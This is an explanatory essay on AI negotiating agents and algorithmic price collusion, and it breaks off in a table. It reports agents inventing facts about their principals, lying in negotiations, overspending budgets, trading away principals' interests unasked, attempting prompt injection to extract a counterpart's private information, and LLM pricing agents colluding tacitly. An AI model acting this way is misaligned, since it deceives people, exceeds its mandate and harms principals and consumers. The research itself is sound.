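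Agents can also agree too slowly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models with a theoretical benchmark for supply-chain bargaining, in which rational parties agree within two rounds whenever a deal is worthwhile. The language models took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. When delay shrinks the surplus, the extra rounds cost money even if the parties reach a deal.

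The largest study of what makes agents agree is a competition at MIT, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). Its 278 participants wrote prompts, the instructions that tell an agent how to behave. They came from more than 40 countries, and some knew a lot about negotiation while others knew more about computers. Their agents took part in 180,098 negotiations, some over a single price, such as that of a chair, and others over rental or employment contracts with several terms. GPT-4.5, a language model, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness in pursuing one's own interests).

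Across all negotiations, warm agents earned more for themselves and created more joint value than cold ones because they reached deals more often. In the contract negotiations that ended in agreement, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than less dominant ones. Dominant agents also claimed more in the price negotiations, but they reached an impasse more often. In the transcripts, warm agents asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, both of which correlated with agreement. Dominant agents had longer conversations, which correlated with impasse.

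Whether a warm agent earns more than a dominant one therefore depends on what the seller earns when a negotiation fails. In an invented example, a warm agent closes 90% of its sales at an average profit of 27, and a dominant agent closes 70% at 33. If a failed sale earns nothing, the warm agent averages 24.3 per negotiation and the dominant one 23.1. If the seller can always sell elsewhere for a profit of 10, the dominant agent does better, averaging 26.1 to the warm agent's 25.3. A firm with plenty of other customers would need to check this before copying the competition's winners.

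The competition also can't show that warmth itself caused the deals. Participants chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who chose warmth may also have written better prompts in other ways. The analysis controlled for dominance but not for everything else in the prompts. Vaccaro and colleagues found that some of the variation in performance came from tactics specific to AI, such as telling an agent to reason step by step before replying or to conceal its strategy.

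### Creating surplus, compared with people

When a negotiation covers several terms, the parties can create value by trading them. A job candidate who cares most about the starting date can accept a lower salary in return for the date they want, which suits an employer who cares most about cost. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in AI models with cases from a business school's MBA negotiation course. Each side had private information and six rounds to agree. In one case, 23 pairs of students negotiated a job offer, and each model negotiated it with a copy of itself.

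The researchers ran each model twice, once unmodified and once with a planning aid that made the agent track what the other side seemed to want and set goals and tactics for each round. The scores below measure joint surplus on a normalised scale.

| Negotiators | As they came | With the planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
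| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |
| Pairs of students | 0.874 | |

Without the aid, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, while several others, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1, did significantly worse. With the aid, no model did significantly worse. The strongest models gained almost nothing from it, presumably because they already planned this way.

These scores come from 13 models that Zhu and colleagues selected from 326, partly by testing whether each could complete this same job-offer case and whether it would walk away when no acceptable deal existed. A firm that picks a cheap model without such tests should expect worse scores. The human benchmark comes from only 23 pairs of students at one school, although they had just taken a negotiation course, which most people haven't.

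Two groups can create the same surplus in different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90, they can share a gain of 70 cents by trading a blue chip for green ones. The researchers recruited 216 people, paid them according to their gains, and then gave the same starting positions to language models and to a program written for the game. The program estimated how likely each possible set of values was and updated its estimates after every acceptance or refusal.

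In the three-colour version, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible surplus, and groups of language-model agents achieved up to 62%. People proposed trades that looked fair, but others often refused them. Agents built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, made cautious offers that gave much of the gain to the other side, and other agents usually accepted.

The specially written program asked for the most, had the most offers refused and still created the most surplus, between 74% and 80% of the maximum across versions of the game. In the MIT result, dominance was associated with impasse, but tough offers are much less risky when there is time to make another. A refusal in the chip game uses up only one of nine turns, and the other players learn something from it about the refuser's values, whereas an impasse over a chair leaves both agents with nothing.

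Qian and colleagues never mixed the three kinds of player in a group, so GPT-4o's generosity benefited only other copies of GPT-4o and did its group no harm. Against the more aggressive program, that generosity might have moved most of the gain to the other side, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

None of the groups could be sure of reaching the maximum, because the players' values were private. Revealing more information can make outcomes worse, however. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) found that full disclosure lowered welfare in double auctions, markets in which buyers and sellers both submit prices. This may be because a trader who knows how much others stand to gain can hold out for a larger share.

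### Strong agents against weak ones

The split of the surplus matters most when the two sides have agents of different quality. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting the employees.

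Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants did not know how the runs differed or which one would count. The run that counted used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price of about $20. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

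Such a price difference moves money from one principal to the other without changing the total surplus. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents, which could have increased the surplus if the extra trades were beneficial. Prices alone are not enough to determine whether they were, because a price reflects how the parties divided the gain but not its size.

Anthropic also found that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic estimated when it compared the same items, so part of it may reflect differences in what each pairing traded. The agents chose their own trading partners and purchases, so even the smaller estimate is less reliable than one from randomly assigned deals.

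People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the usual statistical test to detect a preference, so the test could have missed a moderate ability to notice. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence because they were almost identical.

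The losing party might not notice because it sees only its own deal. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle sees a sale at an acceptable price, and would learn only from a parallel run that it could have sold for $65. Real markets have no parallel runs, but a firm could get a rough equivalent by sending a second agent to ask for quotes on a sample of its purchases.

Other experiments have found similar gaps. Anthropic compares its result with Zhu, Sun, Nian, South, Pentland and Pei (2025), who also found that larger models negotiate better. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the models reached agreement at similar rates, but Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the bargaining range on average and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. No model pushed a supplier's price down to its costs. The agents also bought little from the suppliers that conceded least, which made up 11% of the honest suppliers (48 of 424) but received 4.8%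 of the spending. A supplier that concedes little to agents can therefore lose more in sales than it gains from higher prices.

Strong agents can also compete with trained people. Zhu and colleagues had MBA students negotiate with agents in 89 completed sessions over the price of a property and 55 over a job offer. The students received coaching for the job-offer case just beforehand. GPT-5 matched or outperformed the students. In the property case, students always played the seller, so it is harder to separate the agent's skill from any advantage of being the buyer.

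On 5 December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relayed an announcement from Yale University about which of five leading models bargains best. The announcement named neither the models nor the winner. Its numbers match those of *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which is probably the study in question. That study tested DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which gives 25 pairings with an average of 600 negotiations each. All five models date from 2025, so their ranking would be a poor guide to choosing an agent now. The method may be more useful, because the study also uses the simulated market to train agents to negotiate. If such training works, differences in how well agents bargain will depend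 on who pays for the training as well as on which general model each agent uses.

Access to strong agents could narrow differences between people or widen them. Vaccaro makes both points in 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times report. A good agent could give professional negotiating skill to someone who has no time to learn it and can't afford to hire a negotiator. But if the best agents go mainly to people with the most resources, they will reinforce those people's advantages. Project Deal's results make the second possibility harder to deal with, since people who don't notice a loss have no reason to complain or switch agents.

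### Fidelity to the principal

An agent can bargain well for something its principal doesn't want. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, measured how accurately agents inferred their principals' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each participant also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare this ranking with the agent's.

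The agent and the person agreed on the order of 61% of pairs among the ten books, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is still a weak basis for spending someone's money. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because of what the agents did not know about their principals.

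In Project Deal, an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had guessed his taste so accurately, but a second copy of a snowboard is worth much less to its owner than the first. Asking him first would have prevented the purchase. Another agent spent $3 of its principal's money on 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself, and this was faithful because its principal had told it to buy itself something for under $5. Someone who looked only at the purchases could easily call the snowboard a success and the ping-pong balls a failure.

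Agents may also misrepresent their principals to others. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent in Project Deal invented personal details, including a recent move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was role-playing a person chatting online. The inventions did no harm, and the day with the dog went ahead. In the sale of a house or a business, a made-up fact about the principal could lead to a lawsuit.

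Deliberate lies are harder to judge because they might help the principal. Zhu and colleagues measured lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while rates for xAI's models were in the single digits or low double digits. A lie about another offer may win a better price, but the principal bears the risks of a damaged relationship and legal liability, and probably never agreed to take them. A measure of fidelity should therefore cover how an agent gets a deal as well as the deal's terms.

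Spending limits are easier to check, but agents sometimes break them too. Zhu, Sun and their co-authors found buyers' agents that went over budget, as in the sale at 110 in the table above. A program that blocks payments over the limit can prevent this, but it would not have stopped the purchase of the duplicate snowboard, which was within budget.

The other side may also try to make an agent act against its principal's interests through prompt injection, which is text that tricks a model into following someone else's instructions. According to 凤凰网, an agent in Vaccaro's research tried this to get its counterpart to reveal private information. If the attack works, the victim's principal loses part of the surplus in a way that bargaining theory doesn't cover, because the theory assumes that a bargainer reveals its limit only when doing so is in its interest.

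凤凰网 reports that some agents in Project Swap cooperated by deliberately accepting books lower on their principals' lists so that everyone would get one. Many participants may have approved, since the exercise aimed to get everybody a book they would enjoy. But a company might object if its purchasing agent accepted worse terms to help a struggling supplier, so the agent should ask before being generous with its principal's money. Anthropic is reportedly considering how often agents should consult their users during negotiations, and has explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

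### Do instructions matter less than the model?

Both of Anthropic's experiments suggest that choosing a better model helps more than telling an agent to be tough, but other research has found that prompts matter a great deal. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies varied different things and measured the effects with different precision.

In Project Deal, people who had asked for aggressive bargaining were not significantly more likely to sell their items, and they did not pay less as buyers. Aggressive instructions were estimated to raise the price buyers paid by $0.56, with a p-value of 0.778. These figures imply a margin of error of nearly $4 either way, so the experiment could have missed a saving of $3, which is more than the $2.45 a buyer saved by having the stronger model.

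Sellers who told their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item. Anthropic attributes almost all of this to their asking prices, which were about $26 higher, and the rest was not significant. But the asking price was also an instruction to the agent. These sellers may have owned better things, or a high asking price may have raised the sale price even though a tough tone did not. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because participants chose both their prices and their agents' manner.

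Project Swap is stronger evidence on this point because Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the results more than the instructions did. The instructions still had some effect, and 凤凰网 reports that agents told to be ruthless did slightly better.

The MIT competition found highly significant effects of warmth and dominance, which is compatible with Anthropic's results. The competition included 180,098 negotiations, enough for even a small effect to be statistically significant, while Anthropic's Project Deal had 782 deals across its four runs. The competition also compared only prompts, so it can't show whether changing the model would have mattered more. Anthropic sees some tension between its results and work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. According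 to Qian and colleagues' summary of that work, results varied more between agents than between people negotiating directly, which suggests that differences between people carry over into the prompts they write.

The comparison also depends on how much the models and the instructions differ. Opus and Haiku were the strongest and smallest of Anthropic's models, whereas "friendly" and "tough" are fairly similar instructions for an agent that is trying to reach a deal either way. A test of two similarly strong models, with one careful prompt and one careless one, could easily show that the prompt matters more than the model.

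*PieArena* tested a planning aid, a more substantial change than adding a sentence to a prompt, though a firm can still make it without changing its model. The aid cut the gap in joint surplus between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 by nearly half, from 0.206 to 0.110. It also raised Claude Opus 4.5 from significantly below the students to slightly above them. The result concerns how much surplus is created, however, and a weaker agent that plans better might still get a smaller share of it.

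Current evidence suggests that telling a weak agent to bargain hard is unlikely to make up for its weakness. A better model or planning procedure is more likely to improve its bargaining. The agent would still lack facts about its principal, such as whether they already own a snowboard, and the easiest way to get these may be to interview the principal for longer.

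## Tacit collusion: what it is and how pricing algorithms reach it

Unlike agents that haggle over a sale, the pricing agents of rival sellers usually exchange nothing. Each sets a price that the others can see, yet prices can still settle well above the competitive level. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the idea that pricing algorithms might cause this by themselves emerged around 2015. It became a heated topic after Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020).

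### Telling tacit collusion from other causes of high prices

In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, through strategies that respond to what the others do. The competitive level is the Nash equilibrium price of a single round, such as the low price in the petrol game. In explicit collusion, rivals communicate and agree to limit competition, for example at a secret meeting. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes the tacit form as the ability of a few sellers to coordinate on higher profits at consumers' expense, even without an explicit agreement.

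Suppose two petrol stations, North and South, both raise their price from €1.70 to €1.80 a litre in the same week. To understand why, it helps to look beyond the price to their margins (price minus cost), and to imagine that one station cuts its price for a day.

| Why both charge €1.80 | Margins | What a one-day price cut would do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit collusion: the managers agreed on it | Higher | The rival retaliates, and the cut loses money overall |
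| Tacit collusion: each station's strategy answers price cuts | Higher | The rival retaliates, and the cut loses money overall |
| Poor learning: neither station has found out that cutting pays | Higher | The cut makes money |
| Common costs: crude oil rose by 10 cents a litre | Unchanged | The cut loses money even if the rival does nothing |

Explicit and tacit collusion can produce identical prices, so only evidence of communication separates them. Profit margins are enough to tell whether high prices come from a common rise in costs. Poor learning by the algorithms is the hardest cause to rule out, because that requires knowing how a rival would have responded to a price cut that never happened.

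Most economists treat that response as central to the definition of collusion. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who counts high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments gives each firm a reason to keep its price high.

### When the threat of a price war is enough

The standard theory shows when such a scheme works. Suppose *n* firms sell the same product at the same cost and every buyer goes to the cheapest. If they compete only once, the price falls to cost. Let *M* be the market's total daily profit at the monopoly price, the price that a single seller would choose. If all the firms charge that price, each earns *M*/*n* a day.

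A firm that undercuts the others by one cent takes nearly all of *M* that day. The others then price at cost forever, so no firm earns any profit from the next day on. This threat is credible because pricing at cost every day is itself an equilibrium, in which a firm that raised its price alone would sell nothing.

If a euro of profit tomorrow is again worth *d* today, keeping the price high earns (*M*/*n*)/(1 − *d*) in total, while cutting earns *M* once. Keeping the price high is at least as good if 1/*n* ≥ 1 − *d*, which means

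*d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

*d* must be at least 0.5 with two firms and 0.875 with eight. If *M* is 80 and *d* is 0.8, each of two firms earns 40 a day by colluding, worth 200 in total, so it does better to keep colluding than to take a single gain of 80. Each of eight firms earns only 10 a day, worth 50 in total, so it does better to take the 80.

Real firms are usually patient enough to meet this condition. A firm that discounts profits at 5% a year has a daily *d* of about 0.9999. Even if its rivals took two years to notice a price cut, *d* for a two-year round would be about 0.91, which still satisfies the condition for eight firms. Fast software makes the condition even easier to meet, because it shortens the time in which a price-cutter can profit.

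If patience were all that mattered, tacit collusion among eight firms should be common, but the formula leaves out most of the difficulties. It assumes that the firms are identical, that all of them see every price and that no new seller enters. It also doesn't explain how they would arrive at the high price when charging cost every day is an equilibrium too. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, questions whether price signals are enough when firms differ and disagree about what the collusive price should be. Calvano and colleagues cite early laboratory experiments in which people colluded tacitly often in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in larger groups, though later experiments have given less clear results.

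### How Q-learning works

Most research on whether software can find the high price by itself has used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error that Watkins proposed in 1989. A Q-learning program keeps a table. In our petrol example, each row stands for a pair of prices that the stations might have charged yesterday, and each column for a price that the program could charge today. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, today's and all later profit discounted by *d*, from charging that price after those prices. Every day the program does the following:

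1. It finds the row for yesterday's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row. Sometimes it explores, which means charging a random price to gather information.
3. It records the day's profit and both stations' prices, which determine tomorrow's row.
4. It updates the cell it has just used. The new estimate is (1 − *α*) × the old estimate + *α* × (today's profit + *d* × the highest estimate in tomorrow's row). The learning rate *α* sets how much weight new experience gets.

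Suppose North's program has *d* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.15. After a day of high prices, its estimates are 80 for keeping its price high and 85 for cutting it, so it cuts and earns 14. South will respond with low prices, and the best estimate in the row that North reaches is 60. The estimate for cutting becomes 0.85 × 85 + 0.15 × (14 + 0.9 × 60), or 82.45. After two more such updates it is 78.4, which is below 80, so the program keeps its price high if the other estimates haven't changed.

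None of these steps refers to a rival, a threat or an agreement. The program treats South's price as part of its environment. A single Q-learner in a stable environment finds the best strategy under fairly mild conditions, but when two learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing, so theory offers no guarantee about the result.

### The experiments that started the debate

Earlier simulations had produced high prices. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners restricted output, which raises prices. But the Q-learners restricted it even more when they had no memory and so couldn't punish rivals, which looked like poor learning rather than collusion. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined the programs' strategies as well as their prices.

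In their main experiment, two programs sold similar but not identical products, so a seller that raised its price slightly lost only some of its customers. Costs were 1, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price was about 1.9. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The programs chose at random at first and explored less over time. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

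They measured collusion by the profit gain, defined as (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit). It is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. In the petrol game, where the competitive profit is 6 and the monopoly profit is 10, a station that earned 9.4 would have a profit gain of 0.85.

The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the settings, and 85% in the case the researchers studied most closely. In about half of the sessions in that case, each program was playing a best reply to the other, and on average a program's strategy earned only 0.2% less than the best one available. The programs priced almost competitively when collusion was unsustainable in theory. Without memory they made only modest extra profits, and when the researchers lowered *d* to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%.

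In the most informative test, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single round and let both carry on as they had learned to. The other program cut its price in the next round. If they had been charging 1.78, for instance, it dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. The first program kept its price low too. Both then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases they were back where they started after five to seven rounds. The punishment made the initial cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3–4%.

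After a small forced price cut, both prices fell further before they recovered. This indicates punishment, because prices that were simply drifting back to their resting point would not have fallen further. The punishment was much milder than the permanent price war in the textbook derivation. A strategy of permanent price war would not last among programs that explore, because a single random price cut would start one.

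Collusion weakened as the number of firms grew, but less than it does among people. The profit gain was 64% with three programs and 56% with four. It was 71% when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's. The biggest obstacle was a competitor that entered and left the market at random. This brought the profit gain below 60% and made cheating profitable in a sizeable share of cases. In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) rewrote the code in another programming language and confirmed both the 70–90% range and the punishments.

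These programs are very simple by today's standards, and an agent built on a language model doesn't start from an arbitrary table. The experiments still showed that collusion needs neither communication nor instructions to collude, and they gave later researchers a test for it.

### Evidence from petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in German petrol prices. These prices are public, which gives researchers good data and lets pricing software track every rival. However, nobody publishes a list of the stations that adopted learning software from 2017 on.

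Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They classified a station as having adopted the software if at least two of these four behaviors changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

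Simply comparing these stations with the rest could mislead, because a station might adopt the software at the same time as it gets a better manager. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. Their reasoning was that a brand's headquarters may subsidise the software for all its stations, whatever is happening at any one of them.

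By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. It had no such effect at stations without local competitors, so better forecasting of demand probably doesn't explain the increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and margins were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In a 2020 draft of the study, Assad and colleagues reported that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption. They argue that software that was simply unable to compete would have raised margins at once.

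The margins are measured above the price of crude oil, and the comparison is between stations in the same period, so a common rise in costs can't easily account for the result. The instrument is a weaker point. If headquarters introduced the software together with a general policy of charging more, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of that policy. But such a policy should also have raised margins where only one of the stations adopted the software, and margins didn't rise there. The study can't establish whether neighbouring stations bought their software from the same supplier. If they did, the supplier might have coordinated their prices, which would be different from programs learning to collude separately.

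In Sweden, by contrast, *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) found that margins at stations with AI were on average somewhat lower than before, although these stations charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. The study used data on exactly which station used which algorithm between 2021 and 2023. Only a handful of Swedish stations used AI, however, so few of them can have faced a rival that also did. The German study found no increase in margins where rivals did not use AI, so the two results are compatible, but the Swedish one shows that learning software does not always raise prices.

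Software can also raise prices without collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study by Brown and MacKay in which all sellers' prices rose when some sellers adopted faster pricing technology than others. A slow seller gains little from cutting its price if a faster seller can undercut it within the hour.

### Objections to the experiments

Calvano and colleagues' programs learned slowly. In a typical setting they needed 850,000 rounds, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour. The researchers argued that profits began to rise long before learning finished, and that firms could train their programs in simulations before using them. The second argument is only partly convincing. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old rival, though the gain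 then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

Newer algorithms reduce the delay. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced the table with neural networks, which apply what they learn about one price to similar prices and explore most where their estimates are least certain. These programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly prices. The punishments they learned made a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36% of tests, but when a cut was profitable, the gain was typically hundredths of a percent. Six years is still longer than the German stations took, but commercial software starts with a station's past data rather than from nothing.

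Critics also point out that the programs in these experiments are usually copies of the same algorithm. If two copies explore in step, they never find out what happens when only one cuts its price. In the petrol game, they would compare 10 each with 6 each and never see the 14. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) calls a statistical version of this "spontaneous coupling" and finds that it happens when programs explore too little. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners with memory can learn to cooperate, but the proof concerns programs that play against themselves.

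This objection limits how far the results apply, but they remain relevant because rival firms can often buy the same product. For example, the Danish company a2i Systems advertised its pricing software to several German petrol brands. Whether programs collude also depends on the algorithm's design. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a proof that collusion disappears if programs update their estimates for every price in every round, including prices they didn't charge. A firm can do this only if it can work out what those other prices would have earned.

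The most fundamental objection is that the collusion may be only apparent. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated algorithms that use batteries to buy, store and sell electricity. The algorithms quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin show that poor exploration could be the cause, rather than sophisticated strategy. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls collusion "genuine" when rewards and punishments sustain high prices, and "spurious" when high prices persist because the algorithms have failed to find a profitable price cut.

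Spurious collusion can also arise when two firms each estimate demand from their own prices and ignore the other's. If both prices happen to rise together, neither firm loses many customers to the other, so both conclude that buyers don't much mind high prices and raise them again. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies this kind of error, partly with a model of demand for rented flats in the United States.

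The forced price cut largely answers the objection for Calvano and colleagues' own programs, because in more than 95% of cases the cut was unprofitable. Nobody has run that test on the German stations. The stations' faster matching of price cuts looks like punishment, but a simple rule of matching competitors' prices would also produce it. The slow rise in margins fits genuine collusion but could also fit errors that build up over time.

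Buyers pay the same in either case, but the remedies differ. A firm whose software has overlooked a profitable price cut has a reason to fix the software, and Calvano and colleagues expect firms to discard programs that perform very badly. Abada and Lambin find that a regulator could also get better outcomes by intervening while the algorithms learn. Neither remedy would work against software that had correctly learned that price cuts are unprofitable.

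### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that high prices can arise without threats or mistakes. This case falls outside the distinction between genuine and spurious collusion, which attributes high prices to one of those two causes.

One seller in the model uses a no-regret algorithm. Over a long period, such an algorithm earns on average at least about as much as the best single price would have, whatever the rival does. This is a natural standard for a pricing program, and many well-known algorithms meet it. The other seller then looks for a profitable way to price against this algorithm. It may even ignore the first seller's prices and draw its own at random from a fixed list.

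For example, suppose that two sellers have no production costs, buyers will pay up to €10, and everyone buys from the cheaper seller. Competition would bring the price down to a cent or two. The second seller charges €10 on a random 45% of days and €4 on the rest, whatever the first seller does. If the first seller charges just under €10, it sells on 45% of days and averages €4.50 per buyer. If it charges just under €4, it sells every day but averages only €4. The first seller's algorithm therefore learns to charge just under €10. The second seller sells on the other 55% of days and averages €2.20, and buyers pay about €6.70 on average.

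The second seller can't do better by charging €9.98 every day, because the algorithm would learn to charge €9.97, and the price would fall from there. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' numerical results suggest that prices in this model can reach at least 74% of the monopoly level, or €7.40 here. They also prove that such a pair of strategies can be a Nash equilibrium if the first seller's algorithm meets a stricter version of the no-regret standard. But if both sellers use algorithms that meet the stricter standard, prices become competitive, so whether an algorithm is safe depends on what it competes against.

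The algorithm reacts to a rival's price only by setting its own most profitable price, and it never gives up profit to punish anyone. One could still call this reaction a threat, since fear of it keeps the second seller from undercutting every day. But every competitive firm responds to lower prices in much the same way, so a ban on threats that covered this reaction would also cover ordinary competition.

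Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include strategies without explicit threats. Defining it by high prices alone would also count mistakes as collusion. A definition based on strategies that respond to each other works better if the test is whether a firm could gain by replacing its program while its rivals kept theirs, rather than whether the programs punish each other. If a firm could gain, the high price is a mistake it has reason to correct, but if no firm could, the programs are sustaining the price together, with or without threats.

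This change also affects how to test for collusion. In the example, the second seller could charge €9.98 instead of €10 one day and win a sale it would otherwise have lost. One day would hardly affect the algorithm's long-run averages, so the cut would pay, and a test like Calvano and colleagues' would classify the high price as poor learning. An investigator would have to replace the seller's whole program and wait for its rival to adapt to find that undercutting doesn't pay in the long run.

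## Collusion among agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model starts with whatever its training text contained about selling, while a Q-learning program has to learn each market from scratch. That text may well include research on price wars and court records about cartels, groups of firms that agree not to compete. The agent can set plausible prices immediately, and if it can send messages, it can propose a deal to a rival in plain English.

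In the pricing experiments below, the language model itself never changes, unlike a Q-learner's table, which is updated with experience. Each round, the agent receives a prompt containing its goal, its costs, recent prices and its notes from the previous round, and it replies with a price and new notes. Researchers can read, rewrite or delete those notes to find out what keeps prices high.

### Agents that cannot talk to each other

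Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) reported the first result in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each run lasted 300 rounds, which would take less than two weeks at one price change an hour. They told each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the rival was also software. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

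Prices rose well above the competitive level with both prompts that the researchers tried. In one, they reminded the agent not to undermine profitability, and the agents earned close to the monopoly profit. In the other, they told the agent that a price below the competitor's usually sells more, and the profit gain was about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is perfect collusion. This change of emphasis affected prices substantially, even though the undercutting reminder contained nothing new. Agents with the profitability prompt consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting sells more.

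To look for a cause, the researchers rewound the runs to early rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a warning against price wars, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Substituting plans to undercut lowered prices by about the same amount. The plans therefore influence prices. But the effect is small, and only 239 of roughly 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so fear of a price war is probably one cause among several.

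When Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, the average price barely changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689 without the instruction. The agents also mentioned price wars more often in their plans. In theory, only patient firms can sustain collusion. The result is limited evidence against this theory because the instruction didn't specify how strong the preference should be, and a mild preference for early profit is compatible with collusion.

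In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain about 0.43. The newer model colluded less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt, but it still didn't price competitively. Fish and colleagues found a similar effect among buyers. Two agents bidding for the same item in repeated auctions often bid well below the item's value to them when their prompt included a reminder that low bids mean low payments.

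Agents can also avoid competing by selling different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two firms each chose how much of two products to supply, and each gradually withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Nobody had told them to divide the market. But each firm had a cost advantage in one product, so some specialisation would happen under competition too, and the division alone doesn't prove collusion.

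### Markets that mix different models

Rival firms will often use different models, which could make it harder for their agents to settle on a common price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested this in September 2026 with four sellers and the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds without exchanging messages. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

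| The four sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
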